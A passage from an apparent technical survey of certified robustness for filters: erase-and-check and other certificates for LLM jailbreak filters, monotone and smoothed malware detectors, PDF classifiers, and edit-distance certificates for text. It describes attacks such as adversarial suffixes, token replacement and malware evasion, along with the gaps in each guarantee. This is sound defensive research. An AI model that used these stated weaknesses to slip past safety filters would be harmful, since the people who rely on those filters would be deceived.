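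Pisano and colleagues (2025, *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*) raise a similar objection, that a very long or multi-part addition might exceed the certified size. They also say that the procedure's computation grows exponentially and that it runs the defended model repeatedly. In fact, the procedure repeatedly runs the filter, which can be a small model such as DistilBERT, and the number of copies grows exponentially with d only when the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt. For tokens added at the end, each extra token adds one copy.

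Another gap is that the certificate counts added tokens, while people type characters that software then divides into tokens. If the sender inserts text in the middle of a word, erasing it joins the two halves again, because the filter reads each copy as ordinary text. But added characters can merge with their neighbours. Typing "pet" directly after "car" may produce the single token "carpet", and then no copy ends in "car". Chen and colleagues note that even an extra space can change how common tokenizers divide a text. The proof therefore covers added characters only if the original tokens survive or the erased copy still reads as the original text.

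### Later certificates for prompts

Chen and colleagues certify filters against token replacement, an attack that erase-and-check does not cover. They randomly change tokens in many copies of the prompt, have another model try to repair each copy, and then run the filter on the results. On 50 AdvBench prompts, a filter based on GPT-4o provably kept flagging a prompt after about two replacements on average. A much larger number may not be desirable for such short requests, because the researchers estimate that changing about three well-chosen tokens removes the harmful meaning.

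This certificate depends on a very low threshold. The filter flags a prompt if it would flag at least about 1 in 22,000 altered copies, which is close to the rule that a single flag is enough. In a check on six configurations, raising the threshold to 10 percent reduced the certified number of replacements to zero. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts but did not measure the false positive rate on separate ones. The method also takes a lot of computing, with a million altered copies per prompt and about two weeks on eight processors for the full set of tests. In a version meant for added endings, a filter based on Llama 3 withstood an average of 6.4 replacements within a padded region. That figure isn't comparable with the 20 tokens of erase-and-check, which refer to the length of an ending rather than the number of replacements in a fixed stretch of text.

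*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also certifies against a limited number of changed tokens, but it applies the method to the language model that answers the prompt. The defence deletes random parts of the user's text, leaves the fixed instructions around it intact, and trains the model to cope with the gaps. It reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 84.2 to 1.2 percent and kept 94.1 percent of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3 percent for methods that alter single characters. The drop in attack success was measured in tests, and the certificate does not guarantee the same rate against other attacks.

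Some guarantees for prompts depend on assumptions about the attack as well as on which edits are allowed. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that changes random characters, has a certificate that holds if an attack stops working once enough of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, argue that this is rarely true in practice. They allow the altered attack some remaining chance of success and estimate it from data on known attacks. Their guarantee is more realistic, but it would not cover a new attack that withstands changes better than the known ones. Erase-and-check needs no such estimate, because its proof holds for any added text within the limit.

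In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) work with the list of numbers that a filter computes from a text just before its final decision, rather than with edits to the text. They collected these lists for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, with a lower and an upper limit in each direction. The filter's final step is a weighted sum followed by a function that never decreases as the sum increases, so taking whichever limit lowers the sum in each direction gives the point with the lowest score in the box. If the filter flags that point, it flags everything in the box.

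None of the three filters that Kezins and colleagues trained passed this test, and dividing the texts into several smaller boxes didn't help. It is unclear how serious the failures are, because a box with hundreds of dimensions has corners far from any of the texts used to draw it. The researchers could not turn the failing points back into prompts, so perhaps no text corresponds to them. When they replaced the boxes with a statistical model of where toxic texts lie, the certified share ranged from 55 percent for a filter based on BERT to 90 percent for one based on GPT-2. Those percentages describe texts sampled from the fitted model, not texts chosen by an attacker, and neither version of the test establishes which edits to a flagged prompt would leave it flagged.

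## Malware detectors for attackers who replace or delete content

Erase-and-check can't restore a word the sender has replaced, and monotone malware detectors have the same difficulty with replaced code. If an attacker swaps one system call for an equivalent one, the first call's feature value falls and the second's rises, so the score may fall. Gimenez and colleagues address this by processing the features before passing them to a monotone classifier. A PDF malware detector from Columbia University is instead designed for attackers who can change only a limited number of parts of a document, and it covers deletions as well as additions.

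### Every robust detector as a monotone one

Gimenez and colleagues support their approach with a theorem that any robust detector is equivalent to a processing step followed by a monotone classifier. If this is right, requiring a monotone classifier doesn't rule out any robust detector, and with the right processing step it doesn't reduce accuracy.

The proof ranks programs by the detector's score. The processing step turns each program into numbers that rise with its rank, and a monotone second step turns those numbers back into the score. Any classifier can be split this way. Even Filter A from the spam example, which a sender can evade by adding "meeting", can be split by using its score as the processed feature.

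For the combination to be robust, allowed edits must also never lower the processed features. The proof treats this as a consequence of the detector's robustness, but a detector is robust as long as allowed edits leave flagged programs flagged. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an allowed edit lowers a program's score from 0.9 to 0.7. The program stays flagged, so the detector may still be robust, but the edit has lowered the processed feature.

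The proof can be repaired by using the detector's decision instead of its score. The processed feature is then 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 otherwise, and no allowed edit can turn a 1 into a 0. A classifier that flags every program with a 1 is monotone and makes the same decisions as the original detector. The theorem is then correct, but the processing step is the robust detector itself, and the monotone classifier adds nothing. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable processing step exists but doesn't help a designer find one.

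*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that works when attackers can undo their edits. The defence protects classifiers that identify who wrote a program from its source code. Programmers can disguise their style by changing the type of loop or the printing command, without changing what the program does. The defence groups all programs that such edits connect, chooses one version to represent the group, and shows the classifier only that version. Every version of a program therefore gets the same answer, however many edits the programmer makes. In tests, this improved accuracy on disguised code by as much as 70 percent over undefended models. Training took less than 12 hours, compared with more than 20 days for adversarial training, which uses attacked examples.

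Wang and colleagues note that this method can lose accuracy when edits work in only one direction. Adding words is an extreme case. A sender could build any message by adding words to an empty one, so all messages fall into a single group and the filter would have to give them all the same label. A monotone filter is less restricted because it only has to keep flagged messages flagged as words are added.

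### Counting interchangeable features together

Gimenez and colleagues illustrate their detector, ERDALT, with two interchangeable system calls, CreateFile and CreateFileEx. Suppose a program calls CreateFile three times and CreateFileEx once. If the attacker replaces one CreateFile with a CreateFileEx, the counts change from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2, but the total is still 4. Adding calls can only raise the total. A monotone classifier that uses the total instead of the separate counts is therefore robust to both swaps and additions.

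Merging features in this way is an older idea. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik replaced each group of interchangeable words, such as "money" and "cash", with one feature that shows whether a message contains any of them. They also grouped misspellings such as "claerance" with the correct word. Spam filters often use only the most informative words, and they found that this helps attackers, who can replace a word the filter uses with one it doesn't. Filters generally needed more words to perform best against an attacker who adapted than they did without an attack.

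Incer and colleagues merged imports and packers by hand, which required them to know what an attacker could swap. ERDALT learns this from examples of attacks:

1. The designer runs attacks on known malware and records how each feature changes. For the swap above, the change is −1 for CreateFile, +1 for CreateFileEx and 0 for everything else.
2. A linear layer turns the original features into new ones, each a weighted sum of the old. Training penalises the layer whenever one of the recorded changes would lower a new feature.
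3. A monotone neural network turns the new features into a score. The two parts train together, so the layer also learns which features are useful for detection.

Let u be the weight of CreateFile in a new feature and v the weight of CreateFileEx. Replacing CreateFile with CreateFileEx changes the feature by v − u, and the reverse swap changes it by u − v. Neither change can be negative, so u and v must be equal, which makes the feature a multiple of the two calls' total count. If the attacker could swap only from CreateFile to CreateFileEx, any v at least as large as u would be safe. The layer could then also keep a separate count of CreateFileEx and lose less information.

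### When ERDALT's robustness is proved

Suppose an attacker turns program P into P′ with n edits, which change the features by δ₁, δ₂ and so on up to δₙ. If φ is the feature map and L the linear layer, then

φ(P′) = φ(P) + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

L(φ(P′)) = L(φ(P)) + L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ)

If L maps every possible change to non-negative numbers, the processed features of P′ are at least as high as those of P. The monotone network then gives P′ at least as high a score as P, however many edits the attacker makes.

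The proof requires that the set of possible feature changes be finite and known during training, and that the layer handle every change correctly. Training penalises violations but doesn't prevent them, so a designer would have to check the trained weights against every change in the set. In practice, Gimenez and colleagues learned the changes from 1,033 attacked files. They describe the resulting detector as only empirically robust, because an attacker may use edits that don't appear in those files.

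Some features, such as each byte value's share of a file, don't fit the assumption. Adding a byte changes these shares by amounts that depend on the file's length, so there is no short list of possible changes. Combining shares in a weighted sum doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can add any bytes, because adding more of the byte with the lowest weight lowers the sum. The only exception is when all the weights are equal, and then the sum is the same for every file. Gimenez and colleagues report that ERDALT used byte and string features that a simpler method discarded. Where those features are shares, ERDALT's combinations of them may withstand the padding used in the training attacks, but can't withstand every kind of padding.

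### Detection and evasion results

Gimenez and colleagues trained the detectors on Windows programs from 120 malware families and tested them on programs from 550 other families. Most detectors used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. Others used 40 features that the researchers chose because they are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in the file. To measure evasion, the researchers ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that the detector flagged, limiting each attack to 60 seconds.

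| Detector | Features | AUC | Files that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer and ordinary network | EMBER | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT (linear layer and monotone network) | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER without fragile features | 95.2% | 100% |
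| Monotone trees | EMBER without fragile features | 86.7% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |

On the full EMBER features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. Attackers can lower many of these features, so a monotone score does not guarantee robustness. Adding the linear layer to the monotone network raised the share of files on which every attack failed from 71.5 to 96 percent, and also raised the AUC.

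Simpler methods did at least as well. One dropped every feature that any of the recorded attacks had lowered (the table calls these fragile). A random forest trained on the remaining features had a higher AUC than ERDALT and withstood every attack, but it isn't monotone and so has no proof of robustness. Another random forest, adversarially trained on all EMBER features, reached an AUC of 97.6 percent and withstood about 95 percent of attacks. These results give little reason to choose ERDALT over either method unless the designer can list the attacker's edits completely enough for the proof to apply.

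The evasion test was also small. ERDALT's 96 percent means that attacks succeeded on 8 of the 200 files, and even a detector with no evasions in this test could have a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5 percent. With the 40 hand-picked features, the attacks failed against both the ordinary and the monotone network. The monotone network's proof would also cover stronger attacks, but its AUC was 21 points lower. Gimenez and colleagues think the random forest with these features offers the best balance.

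### A PDF document as a tree

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* describes a detector designed for attackers who can delete content, but only from a limited number of parts of a file. A PDF consists of objects, such as pages and scripts, that refer to one another. A PDF reader starts at one object, the root, and follows the references. The shortest paths from the root to the other objects form a tree.

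Each object directly below the root starts a *subtree*, which includes that object and everything reached through it. One subtree holds the pages, for example, and another can contain a script that runs when someone opens the file. Each of the detector's 3,514 features records whether the file contains a particular path, such as /Root/Metadata/Length. These paths belong to 42 subtrees.

The Columbia researchers measure an edit by the number of subtrees it changes. An attacker who adds a thousand pages changes only one subtree, although this may affect as many as 1,195 features. The measure suits malware because it doesn't limit the amount of added content. The researchers then defined five properties, each of which requires a malicious file to stay flagged after one kind of edit:

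- deleting any content from one subtree
- deleting any content from two subtrees
- adding any content to one subtree
- adding any content to 41 of the 42 subtrees
- adding any content to all 42.

The last property corresponds to an add-only attacker. No property covers unlimited additions and deletions together, since a detector robust to both would have to give every file the same label. Satisfying two properties separately also doesn't guarantee robustness to their combined edits. A detector may still flag a file after any single deletion or any single addition but miss it after one of each.

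Some of the deletions remove the malicious script, so the detector has to flag files that have become harmless. The researchers accept this as long as it doesn't cause too many false alarms on ordinary documents.

### Checking every variant with ranges

An attacker who adds content to the pages subtree can choose among up to 2^1,195 combinations of features, far too many to test one by one. The researchers instead give each feature a range, which is 0 to 1 if the attacker can add or delete the corresponding path. All other features keep their values.

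The next step is to calculate the lowest and highest output of each unit in the neural network. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b for a file that contains path a but not path b, and the attacker can add b. The output then lies between −1 and 2. These limits become the input ranges for the next layer, and so on through the network. If the network flags the file even at the worst possible final scores, it flags every variant the attacker could make.

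The calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. If two units both output b, the difference between them is always 0, but their ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. The researchers reduce this problem by tracking how each output depends on the inputs. Overly wide ranges can cause a robust file to fail the check, but never cause a vulnerable file to pass.

Training uses the same calculation. For malicious files, it adjusts the network to reduce both the error on the original file and the largest possible error within the ranges. Additions to one subtree produce 42 sets of ranges for each of 6,867 malicious training files. Training on them took more than an hour and a half, compared with less than a minute for the ordinary network.

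### Verified accuracy for each property

The test set contained 2,698 harmless files and about 3,400 malicious ones from the public Contagio collection. Verified robust accuracy, the paper's main measure, is the certified detection rate on the malicious files. In the table, "delete 1" means deletions from one subtree, "add 1" means additions to one subtree, and so on. All figures are percentages.

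| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Delete 1 | Delete 2 | Add 1 | Add 41 | Add 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.95 | 0.07 | 90.3 | 49.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete 1 | 99.84 | 0.33 | 99.8 | 89.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete 2 | 99.54 | 1.04 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1 | 99.72 | 0.59 | 46.4 | 1.3 | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 41 | 98.96 | 2.30 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 92.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
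| Add 42 | 99.14 | 1.93 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 91.9 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Delete 1 and add 1 | 99.74 | 0.56 | 99.7 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete 1, add 1 and add 42 | 99.15 | 1.89 | 99.0 | 58.6 | 99.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Monotone trees (100 trees) | 99.04 | 1.78 | 7.7 | 0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

(The conclusion of *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* gives 99.68 and 85.28 percent as the results for insertion and deletion, but the detailed results show that both figures are for deletion.)

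Training on additions alone made the network much less robust to deletions. The monotone trees are even less robust to deletions because they depend entirely on suspicious content, which a deletion can remove. Training on one deletion and one addition together gave high robustness rates for both, but raised false positives from about 2 to about 15 of the 2,698 harmless files. Protection against additions anywhere in the file led to a considerably higher false positive rate of nearly 2 percent.

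Some of the certified rates are underestimates. A file that stays flagged after additions to all 42 subtrees also stays flagged after additions to one. The network trained on "add 42" must therefore have a true rate of at least 99.2 percent for "add 1", although the range check confirmed only 91.9 percent. For the monotone trees, the researchers used overall accuracy as the certified rate for additions. The accuracy and false positive figures imply that the trees detected about 99.7 percent of the malware, and the proof covers all the malware they detected.

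### Attackers outside the properties

The researchers also tested attacks that ignored the limits. One made random changes to real malicious PDFs, kept the versions that the detector scored as less malicious, and ran them in a sandbox to check that they still worked as malware. It eventually got all of its nearly 500 starting files past the network trained on one deletion and one addition, but it had to change up to 475 features, compared with at most 133 for the ordinary network. Getting every file past a model took between three days and two weeks.

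This attack had little success against the monotone trees or the network trained on all three properties, partly because it sometimes deleted the malicious script. The researchers therefore wrote attacks aimed at each model. Against the monotone trees, they moved the script to another place where a reader program would still run it. This removed the path the trees had relied on but kept the malware working. Every file evaded the trees with at most 10 feature changes, and in at least one case with a single change.

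The attack on the network trained on one deletion and one addition spread its changes over many subtrees, and even the easiest file needed 263 feature changes to evade detection. The attack on the network trained on all three properties combined both tactics, and after three weeks 44 percent of the files still hadn't evaded it. The guarantee doesn't cover any of these attacks, but training the networks for it made the attacks much harder.

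The detectors did worse when the attacker started with a harmless PDF and inserted the suspicious objects from a malicious one. The finished file lacks the rest of the malicious document, so it isn't a flagged file with a few edits. The ordinary network and the one trained on one deletion and one addition missed all 250 files. The monotone trees caught 48.8 percent, and the network trained on all three properties caught 50.8 percent.

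### Verification for one file or for all files

The networks' certified rates apply only to the test files. Checking new files as they arrive wouldn't give them the same protection, because the attacker may already have edited a file and the check covers only further edits to the version that arrived. It doesn't show whether the attacker started from a file that the detector would have flagged.

The monotone trees don't need a check for each file, because their guarantee against additions covers all files. On this dataset they were also about as accurate as the network trained on "add 42", so verified training offered little benefit against additions alone. However, it also covers deletions. Chen, who led the PDF study, also led the later work on guarantees for all inputs.

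The PDF study also included a model with a built-in guarantee, which works much like erase-and-check but removes one subtree at a time instead of tokens. Its false positive rate was 0.26 percent, less than half that of the network trained on "add 1", and its reported certified rate for that property was 99.97 percent.

That figure may be too high, because the proof only works if the attacker adds a whole new subtree. If the attacker adds pages to a document that already has some, removing the pages subtree also removes the original pages, so none of the shortened versions is the original file. The range check on the trained networks does cover additions to existing subtrees.

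## Guarantees for a limited number of edits of any kind

The PDF detector's guarantees rely on a document's tree structure, and each one covers either additions or deletions. In a plain sequence of bytes or words, an attacker can mix insertions, deletions and substitutions. The *edit distance* between the original sequence and the attacker's version is the smallest number of these edits that turns one into the other. A certificate that covers all three kinds of edit has to assume a limit on this number.

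*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtained such certificates for malware detectors with a form of randomized smoothing that deletes most of the input at random. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to text.

### Voting on copies with most of the text deleted

The method works in three steps:

1. It makes many copies of the input and deletes each token from each copy with probability p, independently of the others. A token is a byte in RS-Del and a word in CERT-ED.
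2. An ordinary classifier, trained on inputs shortened in the same way, classifies each copy.
3. The class with the most votes becomes the verdict.

With p = 0.9, a copy of a 200-word email keeps about 20 words. This method needs only a random sample of copies, so the number of copies doesn't grow with the length of the text, whereas erase-and-check tries every set of tokens up to a certain size.

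Suppose a filter flags 99 percent of the copies of a spam message, and the sender replaces r words. Imagine deleting the same positions from the original and the edited message. Whenever the deletions remove all r replaced words, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. Each replaced word disappears with probability p, so all of them disappear with probability pʳ. In the worst case, the filter flagged every other copy of the original and passes every other copy of the edited message. If μ is the share of copies flagged before the edit, then

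share flagged after the edit ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ)

With μ = 0.99 and p = 0.9, six replaced words leave at least 52.1 percent of the vote, so the filter still flags the message. Seven could reduce the vote to 46.8 percent, so the certificate covers at most six replacements.

The same limit of six holds for any mix of substitutions, insertions and deletions. The proof uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. If a copy of one text keeps only words from this series, the other text has an identical copy, and both copies get the same vote.

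### Why deletions are the cheapest to certify

If the sender's only edit is to insert r words, the deletions remove all of them with probability pʳ. This leaves an ordinary copy of the original message, which the filter flags with probability μ. The share flagged after the edit is therefore at least pʳ × μ, or 52.6 percent for six insertions and 47.4 percent for seven.

This limit of six can't be raised without knowing more about the classifier. Suppose the classifier passes every copy that contains "meeting". If the sender inserts the word seven times, at least one survives in 52 percent of the copies, and the message passes.

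If the attacker instead deletes r words, every copy of the shortened message is also a possible copy of the original, produced when the random deletions remove the same r words. Such copies make up a share pʳ of the original's copies. Only 1 percent of the original's copies pass, so even if all of those are missing the r words, at most 0.01/pʳ of the shortened message's copies can pass. This share stays below half for up to 37 deletions.

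Inserting or replacing words can produce copies that were not in the original vote, and the proof has to assume that the filter misclassifies them. Deletions can only make some of the existing copies more common, so if the filter flagged every possible copy, no number of deletions would help the sender.

For two classes and a simple majority, the limits are as follows, rounded down to a whole number:

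| Attacker's edits | Certified number | With μ = 0.99 and p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions, or any mix | log(1.5 − μ) / log p | 6 |
| Insertions only | log(0.5 / μ) / log p | 6 |
| Deletions only | log((1 − μ) / 0.5) / log p | 37 |

Both papers' formulas give these numbers, but their labels are easy to misread. RS-Del starts from the original file, but its formulas count the edits that would turn the altered file back into it. Its table therefore lists the 37 deletions as insertions. Elsewhere, RS-Del describes the same labels as the edits the attacker can make. A designer who read the table that way would claim protection against 37 insertions when the proof covers only six.

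CERT-ED works backward from the text the filter receives to the originals the sender could have made it from. Here, the 37 does count words the attacker inserted, because removing them recovers the original. If a message passes with this certificate, the sender can't have made it by adding 37 or fewer words to a message the filter would have flagged.

### The deletion rate and the sample of copies

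A higher deletion rate p makes it more likely that the attacker's changes are deleted, but it leaves less of the input for the classifier to use. The deletion rate also limits the number of edits r that can be certified. Even if all copies agree, pʳ must be at least one half, which allows six edits of any kind at p = 0.9 and 13 at p = 0.95. At p = 0.9, certification requires 60 percent of the vote for one edit, 77 percent for three and 97 percent for six.

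High deletion rates don't work for short texts. With p = 0.9, about 35 percent of the copies of a ten-word message are empty. If the filter passes empty texts, it can flag at most 65 percent of the copies, which is enough to certify only one edit.

Even a short text has too many possible copies to classify them all, so the vote share must be estimated from a sample. CERT-ED uses 1,000 copies to choose the class and another 4,000 to compute a lower bound on the true share with 95 percent confidence. If all 4,000 copies agree, this bound is about 99.9 percent. At p = 0.5, certifying even one edit requires a share of exactly 100 percent, which no sample can establish, so the median certified distance at that rate was zero on all five of CERT-ED's datasets.

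Sampling error matters most for the number of certified deletions, because that number depends on how many copies disagree. If the filter flags 3,960 of 4,000 copies, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the share flagged is about 98.7 percent, instead of the observed 99. The certificate still covers six substitutions, but the number of certified deletions falls from 37 to 34. There is also a small chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong. The proof concerns the vote over all possible copies, so a filter that votes on only a sample may occasionally return the other verdict when the full vote is close.

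### Certified distances for malware

RS-Del's underlying classifier is MalConv, the network that reads a program's raw bytes. Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on two collections of Windows programs, Sleipnir2 from public sources and VTFeed from VirusTotal. The table gives the results for Sleipnir2 and the ceiling that each deletion rate sets.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy, no attack | Median certified edits | Ceiling |
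|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The typical file already gets almost the largest certificate that the deletion rate allows, so a better classifier could hardly increase it. A much larger certificate would require a higher deletion rate, but accuracy drops sharply as that rate rises from 99.5 to 99.9 percent.

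The paper's main result is a certified accuracy of 91 percent at a distance of 128 bytes. For 91 percent of test files, the detector's answer is correct and provably stays the same after any 128 edits. The figure covers harmless files as well as malware, so it isn't a certified detection rate, and it applies only to Sleipnir2. On VTFeed, accuracy fell from 98.9 percent to 92.1 percent with 97 percent of bytes deleted, and to 86.9 percent with 99 percent deleted. At either deletion rate, the method can certify at most 68 edits.

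The median distance of 137 bytes is about 0.06 percent of a file's size, which implies that a typical file has roughly 250,000 bytes. A copy would keep about 1,250 of them. MalConv can still classify most files from these scattered bytes, which suggests that it relies more on a file's general makeup than on specific instructions.

Huang and colleagues argue that 128 bytes is a meaningful distance. They ran a set of YARA rules, which antivirus analysts use to search for known patterns, and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83 percent of the matches. An attacker could defeat most of these rules with fewer than 128 edits. But an attacker who faces RS-Del has no reason to stop at 128. Of six published attacks tested with no limit on the number of edits, four produced files well outside the certified distance. Appending one kilobyte of unused data exceeds that distance, whereas a monotone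 detector can withstand additions of any length.

RS-Del still helped against these attacks. It had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six, and one attack's success rate fell by 20 percentage points.

Lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file as malware extends the certificate. With 99.5 percent of bytes deleted, a lower threshold raised the median certified distance for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. By the formula, a distance of 582 requires the detector to flag a file when only about 5 percent of its copies look malicious. Erase-and-check lowers the threshold further, flagging an input if even one of its copies is flagged.

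The method can also delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes. Rewriting an instruction then counts as one edit, however many bytes it changes. This way of counting is closer to how an attacker would modify a program.

### Certified distances for text

CERT-ED counts edits by word, so a misspelling such as "vi@gra" is a single substitution, however many characters the sender changed. Writing "fr ee" for "free" counts as two edits, a substitution and an insertion.

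Huang and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa as the underlying classifier. The five datasets cover news topics (AG-News), film reviews (IMDB), spam (SpamAssassin), unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews). For each deletion rate, the columns give accuracy without an attack and the median number of certified edits.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy, nothing deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
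|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 edits | 87.8%, 3 edits | 25.1%, 0 edits |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 edits | 85.6%, 3 edits | 68.0%, 6 edits |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 edits | 97.8%, 10 edits | 84.2%, 25 edits |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 edits | 96.1%, 10 edits | 86.9%, 19 edits |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2%, 5 edits | 92.1%, 8 edits | 85.8%, 16 edits |

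The spam results are the best. The filter loses only 0.2 points of accuracy when it is given one word in 20, or about 11 words of an average message. Spam evidently differs from ordinary mail in so many words that a small random selection is enough to tell them apart. Film reviews are harder because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and most copies will have lost it. On AG-News, deleting 99 percent of the words leaves about two thirds of the copies empty, so the classifier does no better than guessing among the four topics.

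The median distances also set a minimum for certified accuracy. With 95 percent of words deleted, at least half of the messages in the spam test had a certified distance of 10 or more, and the filter misclassified 2.2 percent of all messages. So at least 47.8 percent of messages were both correctly classified and certified against 10 edits. These accuracies combine spam and legitimate mail, so they don't measure how often the filter would block legitimate mail.

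Ten edits are about 4 percent of an average message in the spam collection. A guarantee for ten edits would cover a spammer who disguises a few telltale words, but not a good word attack that adds 100 words. Raising the guarantee from 10 to 25 edits lowers accuracy to 84.2 percent, which is too low for a mail filter.

Smoothing also worked well against attacks with no certified limit. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones, reduced the ordinary spam classifier's accuracy to 36.2 percent, while CERT-ED's stayed at 95.5 percent. On film reviews, the figures were 8.0 and 54.0 percent. Some results of this kind are less informative, because Huang and colleagues counted any attack that took over ten minutes as a failure. One attack ran out of time on every SatNews article, so CERT-ED's accuracy there didn't change.

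A filter that votes on 1,000 copies, each a tenth as long as the message, processes about 100 times as much text as an ordinary filter. Finding the certified distance takes another 4,000 copies, but a filter can classify messages without that step.

### Limiting the effect of one character

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid sampling by limiting how much one edit can change the score. Suppose that inserting, deleting or replacing one character never changes the margin, the difference between the top two classes' scores, by more than G. A text with margin m then keeps its class for up to m/G edits, rounded down. If G is 1 and the margin is 2.7, the certificate covers two edits. Pfrommer and colleagues also divide a margin by a slope, but their slope is measured at one input, while G holds for every text.

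The classifier is a small convolutional network, and each of its steps has its own limit:

1. A table turns each character into a list of numbers. Replacing a character changes this list by at most the largest distance between any two lists in the table. An insertion or deletion adds or removes one list, so its effect is at most the size of the largest list.
2. Filters slide along the text and combine up to ten neighbouring characters at a time. One changed character affects every window that contains it, and the size of the filters' weights limits the total effect.
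3. The network replaces negative results with zero, which can't make a difference between two texts larger.
4. It adds up the results from all positions and gives each class a weighted sum. The difference between two classes' weights limits how far this step can move the margin.

Multiplying these limits together gives G.

Insertions complicate the calculation because they shift every later character by one position, so comparing the two texts position by position would make almost everything look changed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead use a version of edit distance that works on lists of numbers and can realign the unchanged parts. Since the network adds up its results over all positions, the shift doesn't affect the final score.

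This bound is useless for networks trained in the ordinary way. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, G ranged from 129 to 2,850 depending on how the researchers measured distances between lists, and no sentence could be certified against even one edit. They therefore divided each layer by its own limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This reduced accuracy from 86–89 percent to 63–67 percent. A classifier that always chose the more common class would score about 56 percent.

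The next table compares the certificates with a check of every possible single edit. Each row shows the version of the network with the highest certified accuracy for one edit.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Robust to 1 edit, checking them all | Certified for 1 edit | Certified for 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
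| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

On the first three datasets, the bound fails to certify many robust texts because it assumes the worst case at every step at once. Fake-News is the exception. In a larger test on 1,000 of its articles, the certified accuracy was 88.9 percent for one edit, 24.1 percent for five and 4.3 percent for ten. The calculation takes about 0.014 seconds per article, compared with 16 minutes to check every possible single edit.

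These certificates are much weaker than CERT-ED's. On AG-News, CERT-ED was 91.7 percent accurate with 90 percent of words deleted, and its median certificate covered changes to three whole words. The 2025 method was 74.8 percent accurate and certified only 14 percent of texts against changes to two characters. Its advantages are that the certificate has no sampling error and the classifier runs only once.

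The method doesn't yet extend to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A single edit can change how a text divides into tokens, and standard transformers have no finite limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes. Using deeper convolutional networks instead doesn't solve the problem, since both accuracy and certified accuracy fell as Abad Rocamora and colleagues added layers.

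### A certified radius without a proof

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, claim provable guarantees for a smoothed detector that uses features of Windows programs instead of raw bytes. They divide the 2,381 EMBER features into groups of about 50. To classify a program, the detector makes 50 copies of its features. In each copy, it sets 20 percent of the groups to zero and adds random noise to 10 percent of the remaining features. It then classifies each copy and takes a majority vote.

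The paper's certified radius is the noise level multiplied by a number that depends on the vote share. This formula comes from a method that adds normally distributed noise to every feature. The paper does not prove that the formula also works when most features get no noise, and its own review of earlier work calls the original method "not directly applicable" to malware features.

The formula fails in a simple example. Suppose the detector flags a file if one feature is exactly 0 or at least 1, a rule that decision trees can express, and a malicious file has a value of 1. In a random copy, the feature has a 20 percent chance of becoming 0, a 72 percent chance of staying the same and an 8 percent chance of receiving noise, which leaves it at 1 or above half the time. The detector therefore flags about 96 percent of the copies, and with 50 copies the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. But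 if the attacker lowers the feature to 0.99, the detector flags only about 24 percent of the copies, and the file evades detection. If every feature always received noise, such a small change would barely affect the vote.

Even a valid radius of 0.2 might not cover any real edit. Adding one section to a program raises the section count by 1, which exceeds that radius unless the features have been rescaled.

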